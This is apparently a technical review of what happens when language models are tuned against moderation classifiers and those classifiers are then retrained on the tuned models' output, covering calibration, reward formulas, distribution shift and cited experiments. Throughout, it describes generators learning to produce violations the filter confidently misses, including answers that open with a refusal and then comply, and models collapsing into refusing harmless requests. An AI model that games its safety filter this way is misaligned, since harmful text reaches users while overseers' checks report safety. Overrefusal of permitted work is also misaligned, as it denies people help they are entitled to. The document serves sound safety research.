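# Retraining moderation classifiers on outputs of models tuned to pass them

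## How a moderation filter and a model trained to pass it form a loop

A moderation filter, also called a "guard model" or "guardrail", is a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to break a written content policy. Companies that build products on language models put a filter between the model and the user. The language model, or *generator*, writes an answer, and the filter scores it. If the score is low enough, the user sees the answer; otherwise, the user gets a refusal. The filter is typically a smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

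Many developers also use the filter to train the generator, fine-tuning it so that the filter blocks its outputs less often. Ball and Haupt (2026) describe this as standard practice in *Don't Walk the Line*. The filter will eventually need an update, and the obvious source of new training examples is the generator's current output. But training against the old filter has already made the kinds of writing it scored badly rare and the kinds it scored well common, whether or not the scores were right. The old filter's mistakes therefore affect which examples the new filter is trained on.

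Guardrails mostly stay fixed once they are in use, according to *LiSA* (2026), a paper on adapting them without retraining, so many deployments never form this loop. The natural remedy is to collect failures and retrain, but that works poorly when failures are sparse and the only feedback is an occasional user report. The loop is mainly a concern for developers who have a lot of traffic, a labelling budget and control of both models.

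### What the filter takes in and returns

OpenAI's moderation guide for developers describes a typical interface. The developer submits a text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category (harassment, self-harm, violence and so on), along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses something harmful.

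Filters produce the score in different ways. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 version of OpenAI's filter, which has a separate output unit for each of eight categories. Many later filters are chat models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe". Either way, someone has to pick a *threshold* $\tau$, and the system blocks a text $y$ when its score $f(y)$ is at least $\tau$.

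A *violation*, from here on, means a text that breaks the written policy as careful human judgement applies it, whatever the filter's score. The filter can then go wrong in two ways, by flagging a harmless text (a false positive) or passing a violation (a false negative). Here are invented counts for 10,000 outputs:

| | Violations | Harmless texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
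| Passed | 20 | 9,830 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are violations, here 80 of 150, or 53%. *Recall* is the share of violations that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Raising the threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.64 here. Accuracy is close to useless because this filter gets 99.1% of texts right, while a filter that passes everything gets 99.0%. Violations can be even rarer in real use. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

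A filter is *calibrated* if its scores match the frequency of violations. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are violations. A filter that scored every text in the table at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, since 1% of them are violations, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish violations from other texts.

Real filters are not very well calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on twelve datasets. They grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. When judging model responses, the best-calibrated filter was off by 11.4 percentage points on average. Several filters made most of their predictions at 90% confidence or more.

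In a test more relevant to the loop, they ran the filters on answers from ten chat models. Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model, had an F1 of 44% on answers from Llama 2 and 75% on answers from Koala, and its calibration error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which model wrote the text. Some of the F1 gap may just reflect how seldom Llama 2 answers badly, since F1 tends to fall as violations get rarer. These were ordinary chat models, with no sign of tuning against Llama Guard. So a filter's precision, recall and calibration can change with the model that wrote the text, even without such tuning.

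### One round of the loop

The filter at the start of round $t$ is $f_t$, and the reference model, $G_{\text{ref}}$, is the generator before any tuning against a filter. The first filter, $f_1$, is trained on a starting set of labelled texts, $D_0$. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Tune the generator. The developer trains it to earn a reward $r_t(y)$ computed from the filter's score or verdict. The objective usually has the form

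$$\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,[\,r_t(y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the tuned generator's output distribution moves away from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. This tuning produces the generator $G_t$.

2. Sample. The developer collects outputs of $G_t$, either from live traffic or on a prepared set of prompts.

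3. Label. Someone or something decides which of these texts are violations. An *independent* label comes from the policy, without the old filter. An *inherited* label is one that the old filter decided, or that somebody copied from it. The labelled texts are $D_t$.

4. Retrain. The developer fits a new filter $f_{t+1}$ to $D_t$, normally together with some of the older data.

5. Redeploy. The new filter replaces the old one and becomes the next target for tuning.

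In short, $f_t \to G_t \to D_t \to f_{t+1}$.

The old filter $f_t$ can influence $D_t$ in three ways. It always does so through the generator, because $G_t$ was tuned to pass $f_t$. It may also determine which samples go to the annotators, and if the labels are inherited, it supplies those too. A developer can remove the influence on labels fairly easily by paying for independent ones, but the influence through the generator remains.

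Some steps that look like bookkeeping affect the filter's decisions. One is setting the proportions in $D_t$. The Qwen Team at Alibaba reports in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples was enough to flip a filter's verdict on borderline texts. A tuned generator changes that ratio without anyone deciding to. Another is setting the threshold, since a cut-off that suited $f_t$ may not suit $f_{t+1}$. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating as it upgrades the underlying model.

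### The cooperative and the adversarial version

Two rather different projects fit this description, and their results don't transfer automatically from one to the other.

In the *cooperative* version, the generator is the product, and the developer wants it to write acceptable text and wants the filter to be right. The simplest reward is 1 when the filter passes the text and 0 when it doesn't. The Qwen Team tuned a 4-billion-parameter chat model this way, giving a reward of 1 only if their filter judged both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe. A model can collect that reward by refusing every request, so they also tried one that counted helpfulness and penalised refusals. They evaluated the results with two other judges, a much larger Qwen model and a separate guard model called WildGuard, because they worried that the tuned model might game the metric. This precaution is sensible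 because a filter's score is weaker evidence of safety once a model has trained on it.

Published accounts of the cooperative version of the loop each tend to cover only half of it. The Qwen report describes using a filter to train a generator, and OpenAI's 2022 paper describes using production text to train a filter.

In the *adversarial* version the filter is the product, and the generator exists to find its mistakes. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, start from seed texts with known labels. The generator rewrites each seed, in another language if need be, under instructions to keep it harmful or keep it harmless. Its reward is

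$$r_t(y) = -\log p_t(\text{correct label}\mid y)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the current filter gives to the seed's label. A harmful rewrite that the filter scores at 0.9 earns about 0.1, and one that slips by with a score of 0.1 earns 2.3. The filter's own training minimises the very quantity that the generator maximises, which makes the pair a game in the mathematical sense. After each round, Deng and colleagues add the misclassified rewrites to the training set and train the filter again from scratch.

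Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, ran a similar loop for Chinese-language user prompts:

- They trained a first filter on 405,007 labelled prompts.
- An uncensored 8-billion-parameter model rewrote each of these four times, and a second filter trained on the originals plus the rewrites.
- The second filter then judged the rewrites. Those it got wrong became preferred examples for tuning the generator, with priority for the ones that the generator had itself rated as well written. Those it got right became the rejected examples.
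- The tuned generator produced a fresh batch, and the final filter trained from scratch on the originals plus that batch.

In practice, the two versions differ in when the correct label is known. In the adversarial version, it is known before the text is written and doesn't depend on the old filter, though a rewrite can drift until the seed's label no longer fits. In the cooperative version, someone has to check each new output to know whether it is a violation, and there may be few violations to find. The Qwen Team found that safety-trained chat models rarely write unsafe text, and had to get unsafe examples from a base model, which lacks that training.

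Both the adversarial and the cooperative generator can learn to work against the filter, because both are rewarded for violations that the filter scores low. The cooperative generator can also earn its reward by writing something harmless, and the developer hopes it will mostly do that, but the reward doesn't distinguish between harmless text and violations that pass.

### Three ways the data can shift

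A *distribution shift* is a difference between the texts a filter was trained on and those it now classifies. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it more formally as any change in the joint distribution of texts and labels, and takes its classification of shifts from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Three cases matter here, and they require different repairs.

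Covariate shift is a change in the mix of texts that leaves the right verdict on any given text the same. Markov and colleagues encountered it before tuning models to pass the filter was an issue. Their filter did badly on OpenAI's real traffic when they trained it on public and synthetic data. For self-harm, adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.09 to 0.62.

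In prior probability shift, the share of violations changes while violations and harmless texts each look the same as before. If violations in the table above fall from 100 to 20 per 10,000 texts and recall stays at 80%, the filter catches 16 of them and still flags about 71 harmless texts. Precision drops from 53% to 18%, even though the filter hasn't changed. If a score of 0.8 used to mean an 80% chance of a violation, it now means about 44%. Once the new share is known, the scores are easy to correct with Bayes' theorem.

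The policy can also change, so that the same text now deserves a different verdict (concept shift). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest of the three, because the change comes from outside the learning procedure. Old labels become wrong, and someone has to redo them. Policy differences can also look like filter errors. In the Qwen Team's comparison, WildGuard fitted one public safety dataset well but was far too strict for another whose annotators had followed more permissive rules. Comparing $f_{t+1}$ with $f_t$ therefore means very little unless the policy is held fixed.

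Tuning acts through the filter's score, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce all kinds of violations evenly. Suppose the generator originally writes 100 violations, of which the filter catches 80 and misses 20. In an extreme case, tuning removes 75 of the 80 that the filter caught and none of the 20 that it missed. The generator now writes only 25 violations, but the filter catches just 5 of them. Recall has fallen from 80% to 20%, and users still see 20 violations. Adjusting for the lower violation rate with Bayes' theorem can't fix this, because the mix of violations has changed too.

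### From spam filters to language models

The problem is older than language models. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for each change to a message. They pointed out that existing methods for drifting data allowed the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier, as it does in the moderation loop.

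Their experiments give a sense of the stakes. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once a simulated spammer could add up to twenty words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter built to anticipate the spammer's best move missed 93. (When both sides kept moving, the game never settled.)

The analogy with a tuned generator is closer than it may look. The KL penalty plays roughly the same part as the spammer's cost per change. Dalvi and colleagues also had to assume that the adversary knows the classifier's parameters, which they admitted was unlikely for real spammers. A generator in training, by design, repeatedly receives the filter's verdicts on its own outputs. One difference is that a chatbot can change the subject to pass the filter, while a spammer still has to sell something.

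Filters for language-model output became a public product in August 2022, when OpenAI opened a free moderation service for text generated through its own interface (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). Open guard models such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2023 and 2024. By 2025 developers were using such filters to reward models in training as well as to screen their output, which made the loop possible.

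Each step of a round raises open questions. Does tuning against $f_t$ improve the generator's text, or only its score? Do $f_t$'s scores still separate harmful text from harmless text after $G_t$ has trained on them? If not, how can a developer find the violations that the filter misses, and who should label them? When the filter is retrained, what it forgets may depend on which older data the developer keeps and whether training starts from scratch. Over many rounds, does the loop converge, and if so, is the resulting filter good?

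## What training against a filter does to a model's outputs

### How a filter enters training

The simplest way to use a filter in training is to remove the examples it flags before supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. NVIDIA did this for the open model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), using a content-moderation classifier as a last safeguard after other steps meant to make the responses safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's variant for GPT-5, in which a reasoning model with access to the written policy discards examples.

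A filter can also help choose preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. NVIDIA used a moderation classifier this way for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). For harmful prompts, some of the rejected answers were ones the classifier had flagged. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer had to pass the classifier, and the rejected answer was a needless refusal that NVIDIA had produced on purpose. NVIDIA trained a reward model on these pairs and on human preferences, then used it to train the generator. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect the generator indirectly, and the human preferences dilute their effect.

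The most direct way to train against a filter is to use its output as the reward. The Qwen Team used a reward of 1 or 0. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses a graded safety reward, which is the guard model's probability of "safe" divided by the sum of its probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 multiplies a graded safety score by a helpfulness score, so an answer must score well on both to earn a high reward.

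It's less clear how often the filter that screens a product was also used to train its model. OpenAI writes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that it trains its models to respond safely and adds safety classifiers as a further layer, which could describe two unrelated systems or one system used twice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", a phrase too broad to show whether the filter was one of them. The AI company Reflection is more specific in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the judge it describes grades whether the model refused or answered, and on jailbreak prompts it also sees the intent behind the attack. A filter that sees only the finished conversation would make different mistakes. Tuning against one judge and deploying another should weaken the feedback loop, but only to the extent that their mistakes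 differ.

### The ideal result of reward training

The training objective with a KL penalty, given earlier, has an optimum with a simple form. For a given prompt, define

$$G^*(y)=\frac{G_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}G_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

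$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $G$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best generator is $G^*$. Under $G^*$, the probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a text that passes the filter and 0 for one that is flagged. Tuning then multiplies the probability of each flagged text, relative to any text that passes, by $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 0.05 at $\beta=1/3$. The probabilities of texts that pass don't change relative to each other. If a violation that the filter misses was a tenth as likely as a harmless answer that passes before tuning, it still is afterwards.

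On a single prompt, this reward therefore trains the model toward almost exactly the extreme case described earlier, in which tuning removed 75 of the 80 violations that the filter caught and none of the 20 that it missed.

Tuning a model to pass a filter increases missed violations more on prompts where the reference model usually misbehaves, because more probability moves from flagged answers to answers that pass. Suppose the filter flags 90% of the reference model's answers to a harmful request, and the remaining 10% are half missed violations and half harmless. After ideal tuning at $\beta=1/3$, flagged answers fall to 31%, while missed violations grow from 5% to 35%. Harmless answers also grow to 35%, but users see seven times as many violations on this prompt as before.

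As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of flagged texts falls to zero and the probabilities of all other texts rise in proportion. Discarding a model's flagged outputs and training it to imitate the rest would produce the same distribution if the imitation were perfect.

A graded reward such as $1-f(y)$ also ranks the texts that pass. At $\beta=1/3$, a text scored 0.4 loses 68% of its weight relative to one scored 0.02, even though both are under a threshold of 0.5. A violation avoids this loss entirely only if it scores as low as the harmless alternatives.

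Real training doesn't reach the optimum, because it stops after some number of steps and because a neural network can't adjust the probability of each text separately. What it learns on one prompt also changes its outputs on others. The formula is best treated as a description of what training rewards.

### What happens to the violations a filter misses

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, compared a graded reward with a 0/1 reward, using the same judge for both. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. They tuned two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the graded reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, and the 0/1 reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

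They tracked *confident misses*, meaning harmful answers to which Jev gives a harm probability below about 0.07. Each run produced 76,800 outputs, far too many to label by hand, so a second filter, Qwen3Guard, decided which ones counted as harmful. These are the changes between the first 50 steps and the second half of training, for the main runs on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Reward | Confident misses as a share of all answers to harmful prompts | Confident misses as a share of the harmful answers |
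|---|---|---|
| Graded, run 1 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Graded, run 2 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| 0/1, run 1 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| 0/1, run 2 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

In all 11 runs that used Jev's graded reward, training reduced both the harm that Jev could detect and the harm it couldn't, but it reduced the detectable harm faster. The decline was statistically significant in only seven of those runs. With the 0/1 reward, confident misses became more common in absolute terms, as expected from the formula when probability moves from flagged answers to passed ones.

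The match is only qualitative. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 in these runs. At that value the formula would eliminate flagged text, but the overall rate of harmful answers in the first 0/1 run fell only from 17.1% to 16.5%.

The two rewards probably led to different results because the 0/1 reward more often gave every answer to a prompt the same value. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest of the group, so the model learns nothing when all eight earn the same. On harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups under the 0/1 reward and in 70% to 75% under the graded reward. If the filter scores a plain refusal 0.001 and a missed violation 0.03, the refusal earns a higher graded reward, but both earn the same 0/1 reward.

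An ordinary safety benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the untuned Llama model gave harmful answers 29% of the time. Training with the 0/1 reward lowered this to 16% and 17% in two runs, and training with the graded reward lowered it to 4% and 15%. A developer looking only at these numbers would have preferred the graded reward but been willing to release a model trained with either.

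The real level of missed harm is several times lower than the table's labels suggest. Two people checked 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. They often disagreed with each other, and their final verdict was that only 13% were harmful. They checked only answers from graded-reward runs, so no human has confirmed that the increase under the 0/1 reward consists of real violations. That increase was also statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where the other automated judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, found no significant change.

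Confident misses can also increase when the reward is graded. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard and kept the reward graded, confident misses rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b's labels, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers to harmful prompts). Most of these answers began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a developer relying on it as the outside check would have missed almost all of them.

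### Does tuning push text towards the threshold?

Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to avoid being filtered pushes its outputs to just under the threshold, where the filter is least reliable, and that the filter therefore blocks more harmless text and lets more violations through.

The formula doesn't imply that outputs will cluster just below the threshold. A 0/1 reward is the same for all passing texts, whether they score 0.01 or 0.49, and a graded reward favors scores closer to zero. Something else would have to raise the scores, and helpfulness is the obvious candidate, since a detailed answer to a question about fireworks is more useful than a vague one and also looks more dangerous. Suppose the reward includes a helpfulness term that rises from 0.5 for texts scored 0.05 to 0.8 for texts scored 0.45. With a 0/1 safety reward and $\beta=1/3$, training then multiplies the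 probability of the riskier texts relative to the safer ones by about 2.5.

OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 gives the model some incentive to produce outputs close to the limit of the policy, because it favors as much help as the policy allows. But its safety score is graded, which discourages outputs that only barely comply. Yuan and colleagues report that the remaining safety failures became less severe. That would be consistent with a model that sometimes slightly exceeds the limit, but a penalty that grows with severity could produce the same result by itself.

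Outputs could also cluster near the threshold even if training doesn't favor scores close to it. If the reference model's only passing answers to a prompt score just under the threshold, removing the flagged answers makes those borderline ones more common.

Ball and Haupt argue for their claim but don't measure it. None of their experiments trains a model on a plain reward for passing, so there is no before-and-after comparison of scores. Their untuned models also produced little borderline text. Even on jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into misbehaving), 80% to 93% of answers scored below 0.1 or above 0.9. The closest test is the pair of 0/1 runs by Lee and colleagues. Their results suggest the opposite for harmful text, since a growing share of the harm scored far below the threshold, but the figures don't cover harmless text. For now, the claim is a reasonable guess about rewards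 that include helpfulness, but it has little support as a general rule.

### Boundary Guidance

The remedy that Ball and Haupt propose doesn't depend on that claim. It rests on a theorem about the generator and filter taken together. Let $U_0(t)$ be the average value of showing the user a text with score $t$, and $U_1(t)$ the value of blocking it. Assume that showing never becomes more valuable as the score rises, that blocking never becomes less valuable, and that the threshold $\tau$ is where the two are equal. Then the value of making the better choice,

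$$U(t)=\max\{U_0(t),\,U_1(t)\}$$

is lowest at $t=\tau$. The proof is short. Below the threshold, showing is worth at least what it is worth at $\tau$, and above the threshold the same goes for blocking.

For example, suppose showing a harmless text is worth 1, showing a violation is worth -1, blocking is worth 0, and the filter is calibrated. Then $U_0(t)=(1-t)-t=1-2t$, and the best threshold is 0.5. The system's value falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 0.5, and stays at 0 for all higher scores.

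Boundary Guidance turns this into a reward by paying the generator for distance from the threshold:

$$R=u+|t-0.5|$$

Here $u$ is a helpfulness-type score from a separate reward model. The second term gives the same reward to texts scored 0 and 1. The theorem allows this, but in the example above the system gains nothing from texts above the threshold, so the preference for useful answers has to come from $u$.

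Ball and Haupt tuned four models with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, on 7,880 prompts that mixed jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then graded what a user would see after filtering, for harmfulness (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4). A blocked answer counted as harmless and useless. They also trained versions with only one of the two reward terms. Each cell gives harmfulness, then helpfulness:

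| Model | Untuned | Both terms | Filter term only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.15 / 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.11 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.80 | 0.05 / 2.79 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B, with little or no loss of helpfulness. But training with a reward model and no filter signal brought the same model down to 0.03 (last column), and adding the filter term made only Gemma clearly safer. Each result also comes from a single training run, with answers cut off at 96 tokens. The experiments show that one can train on distance from the threshold without severely degrading a reasonably large model, but not that this works better than ordinary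 preference training or a plain reward for passing.

Ball and Haupt acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that it may produce more of the harmful texts on which the filter is confidently wrong. A violation that scores 0.3 gets 0.2 from the filter term, and rewriting it to score 0.02 raises that to 0.48. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the value of a text at each score as given, and tuning changes which texts receive that score. Such texts exist before any tuning. Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in a public test set labelled by people.

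Training a model to make its violations more obvious can also increase harm. In another experiment, Ball and Haupt rewarded high filter scores whenever the prompt itself looked unsafe, on the theory that blatant violations are easier to catch. With Qwen2.5-14B, the filter blocked 305 test answers, up from 33. Harmfulness still rose from 0.14 to 0.27, because the model had become more willing to write harmful answers and the filter didn't catch them all.

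### Collapse into refusal

The other way filter training goes wrong is that the model refuses nearly everything, as Ball and Haupt found with Qwen2.5-0.5B when it was trained with only the filter term. Its helpfulness fell by 34%. On ordinary, harmless instructions, its helpfulness dropped from 3.14 to 1.24, where 1 means a refusal or an equally useless answer.

Ideal tuning would leave helpful answers to harmless questions unchanged, because a decent filter already gives them a very low harm score. But a refusal passes on every prompt, and "always refuse" is much easier to learn than a rule for when to refuse. Ball and Haupt suggest that the small model lacked the capacity to learn anything subtler.

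The effect on helpfulness also depends on the filter. Qwen2.5-7B lost no helpfulness in filter-only training with Llama Guard 2, but its score fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B and from 3.02 to 2.71 with a 125-million-parameter filter. A plausible reason is that a weak filter gives middling scores to many harmless answers, which makes refusing a safer way to score well. The 7B result also depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, filter-only training with Llama Guard 2 reduced the helpfulness of every model except the largest.

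The Qwen Team's experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the cleanest comparison of a filter-only reward (their plain 1 or 0) with a broader one. The hybrid reward was a helpfulness score, capped at −5 if the model refused and at −10 if the filter judged the output unsafe. A refusal was therefore better than a violation but worse than almost any safe answer. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B answering without a reasoning step:

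| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refused | Wins on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Filter-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Much of the 96.6% refusal rate is appropriate, since most of the prompts deserved a refusal. But if the rate covers the whole test set, the model must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, even if it refused all 2,000 harmful ones. The damage seems mostly limited to prompts that resemble the training data, which contained only harmful requests. The model lost only a point on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult everyday requests, and its mathematics scores didn't fall.

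With the hybrid reward, the model learned to give safe answers that weren't refusals, but the two judges differ on how safe those answers are. On the untuned model, Qwen3-235B found about 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard did (52.5% against 35.3%). After hybrid training, it found about seven times as many (13.5% against 1.9%). Tuning may have removed the harm that moderation filters such as WildGuard tend to detect and left more of the harm that they tend to miss. Lee and colleagues found a similar overlap in what another pair of filters missed. WildGuard failed to flag 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had passed with high confidence. The filter-only model's results show no such gap between the judges, presumably because any judge can recognise a refusal.

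Lee and colleagues also got more helpful answers by adding a helpfulness term to the reward on harmless prompts. In the two graded-reward runs without the term, graders preferred the tuned Llama model's answers to ordinary requests over the untuned model's only 23% and 34% of the time. With the term, that rose to 59% and 53%, and the model stayed at least as safe on HarmBench. The term helped less with harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B refused 18% of these, and after training with the term it refused 70% in one run and 27% in the other.

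A model can drift towards refusal even when its reward explicitly penalizes refusing harmless requests. Reflection's judge marked such refusals as failures, but its training mix had five harmful prompts for every harmless one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage, which merged the safety-trained model with a more generally capable one, restored most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals of harmful requests. In earlier experiments with the same data and recipe, increasing model size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut needless refusals by almost half and slightly reduced refusals of harmful requests.

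A generator that refuses too much is a poor source of data for retraining the filter. When Lee and colleagues prepared their human check, 94.5% of the answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labeled safe were refusals. A random sample of such text would give a new filter many similar, easy examples and very few of the detailed, harmless answers that it most needs to learn to distinguish from violations.

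## Why the filter's scores stop separating harmful from harmless text

A filter's precision and recall measure its performance on a particular distribution of text. Tuning the generator changes that distribution, so both figures can shift even though the filter stays the same. The direction of the shift depends on what the generator stops writing.

### The discriminating region

Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are violations. Let $h_1(s)$ be the share of violations that receive the score $s$, and $h_0(s)$ the share of harmless texts that receive it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text with score $s$ is a violation are

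$$\frac{P(\text{violation}\mid s)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{h_1(s)}{h_0(s)}$$

The first factor is the base rate, and the second, $h_1/h_0$, is how much the score changes it. Where this ratio rises with $s$, a higher score means a higher chance of a violation. The filter's *discriminating region* is that range of scores, together with the texts that receive them. If the ratio is flat between 0.05 and 0.2, a text scored 0.2 is no more likely to be a violation than one scored 0.05.

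If the generator's reward depends only on the score, then by the reweighting formula given earlier, ideal tuning on one prompt multiplies the probability of every text with score $s$ by the same factor, whether or not the text is a violation. A text scored 0.9 is therefore as likely to be a violation as before tuning, but the generator now writes almost no texts with that score. Most of the remaining violations have low scores, much like those of ordinary harmless text, so the scores no longer separate the two well, even though the filter could still distinguish the violations the generator wrote before tuning from harmless text.

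The AUROC, a common measure of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for one that scores texts at random. If the only score is a verdict (flagged or passed), the AUROC is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that pass.

### A worked example

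In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 outputs are violations. The filter catches 450 of them and wrongly flags 190 harmless texts. The table shows three possible effects of tuning, assuming that the generator replaces each removed text with a harmless one that passes.

| What tuning removes | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
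| Nothing (before tuning) | 450 | 50 | 190 | 70% | 90% | 0.94 |
| 95% of everything flagged | 22.5 | 50 | 9.5 | 70% | 31% | 0.65 |
| 95% of caught violations, half of false alarms | 22.5 | 50 | 95 | 19% | 31% | 0.65 |
| 95% of all violations, no false alarms | 22.5 | 2.5 | 190 | 11% | 90% | 0.94 |

If caught violations and false alarms disappear at the same rate, precision stays at 70%. A developer who audits only flagged texts will see nothing wrong, although the filter now catches fewer than a third of the violations. The audit also becomes less exact, because 10,000 outputs contain 32 flagged texts instead of 640.

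If false alarms are harder to remove, precision falls to 19%, meaning about four out of five flags are mistakes. Recall is again 31%, because the 50 violations that the filter missed remain.

The bottom row has the lowest precision but is the best outcome. Only 2.5 violations reach users, compared with 50 in every other row, and the filter separates harmful from harmless text as well as before. Precision is low because few violations are left to find. A drop in precision is therefore weak evidence that tuning has failed. The developer also needs to know recall, which requires labels on texts that passed the filter.

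### Why false alarms may outlast violations

With a 0/1 reward, ideal tuning on a single prompt removes caught violations and false alarms at the same rate. Several things can make the two rates differ.

A graded reward suppresses high-scoring texts more than low-scoring ones. If the reward is $1-f(y)$ and $\beta=1/3$, a text scored 0.95 keeps about 6% of its weight relative to a text scored 0.02, while a text scored 0.6 keeps about 18%. If the scores carry any information above the threshold, false alarms will usually score lower than correct flags, so a larger share of them will survive.

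Prompts also differ in how many of the reference model's answers pass the filter. With the 0/1 reward at $\beta=1/3$, ideal tuning cuts a flagged share of 50% to about 5%, but a flagged share of 99% only to 83%. If the false alarms come mainly from harmless questions on which nearly any relevant answer triggers the filter, tuning will remove a smaller share of them than of the violations. The reverse can happen when the reference model almost always answers a harmful request with a violation.

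In some filters, the score depends heavily on the user's prompt, which the generator can't change. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard on 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, each paired with a blank space as the answer. A blank answer can't break a content policy, but the filters gave it an average "safe" probability of 62% to 63% after safe prompts and only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. Such a filter can still flag the answers of a model that has learned to respond harmlessly to harmful requests.

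The other terms in the reward also affect which flagged outputs tuning removes. A helpfulness term or a second safety judge may rate a harmless answer above a violation with the same filter score, making tuning more likely to remove the violation. And since a network can't adjust the probability of each text separately, tuning may suppress violations that share obvious wording all at once, but may have to suppress false alarms with unrelated causes one at a time.

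### Human ratings of detoxified models

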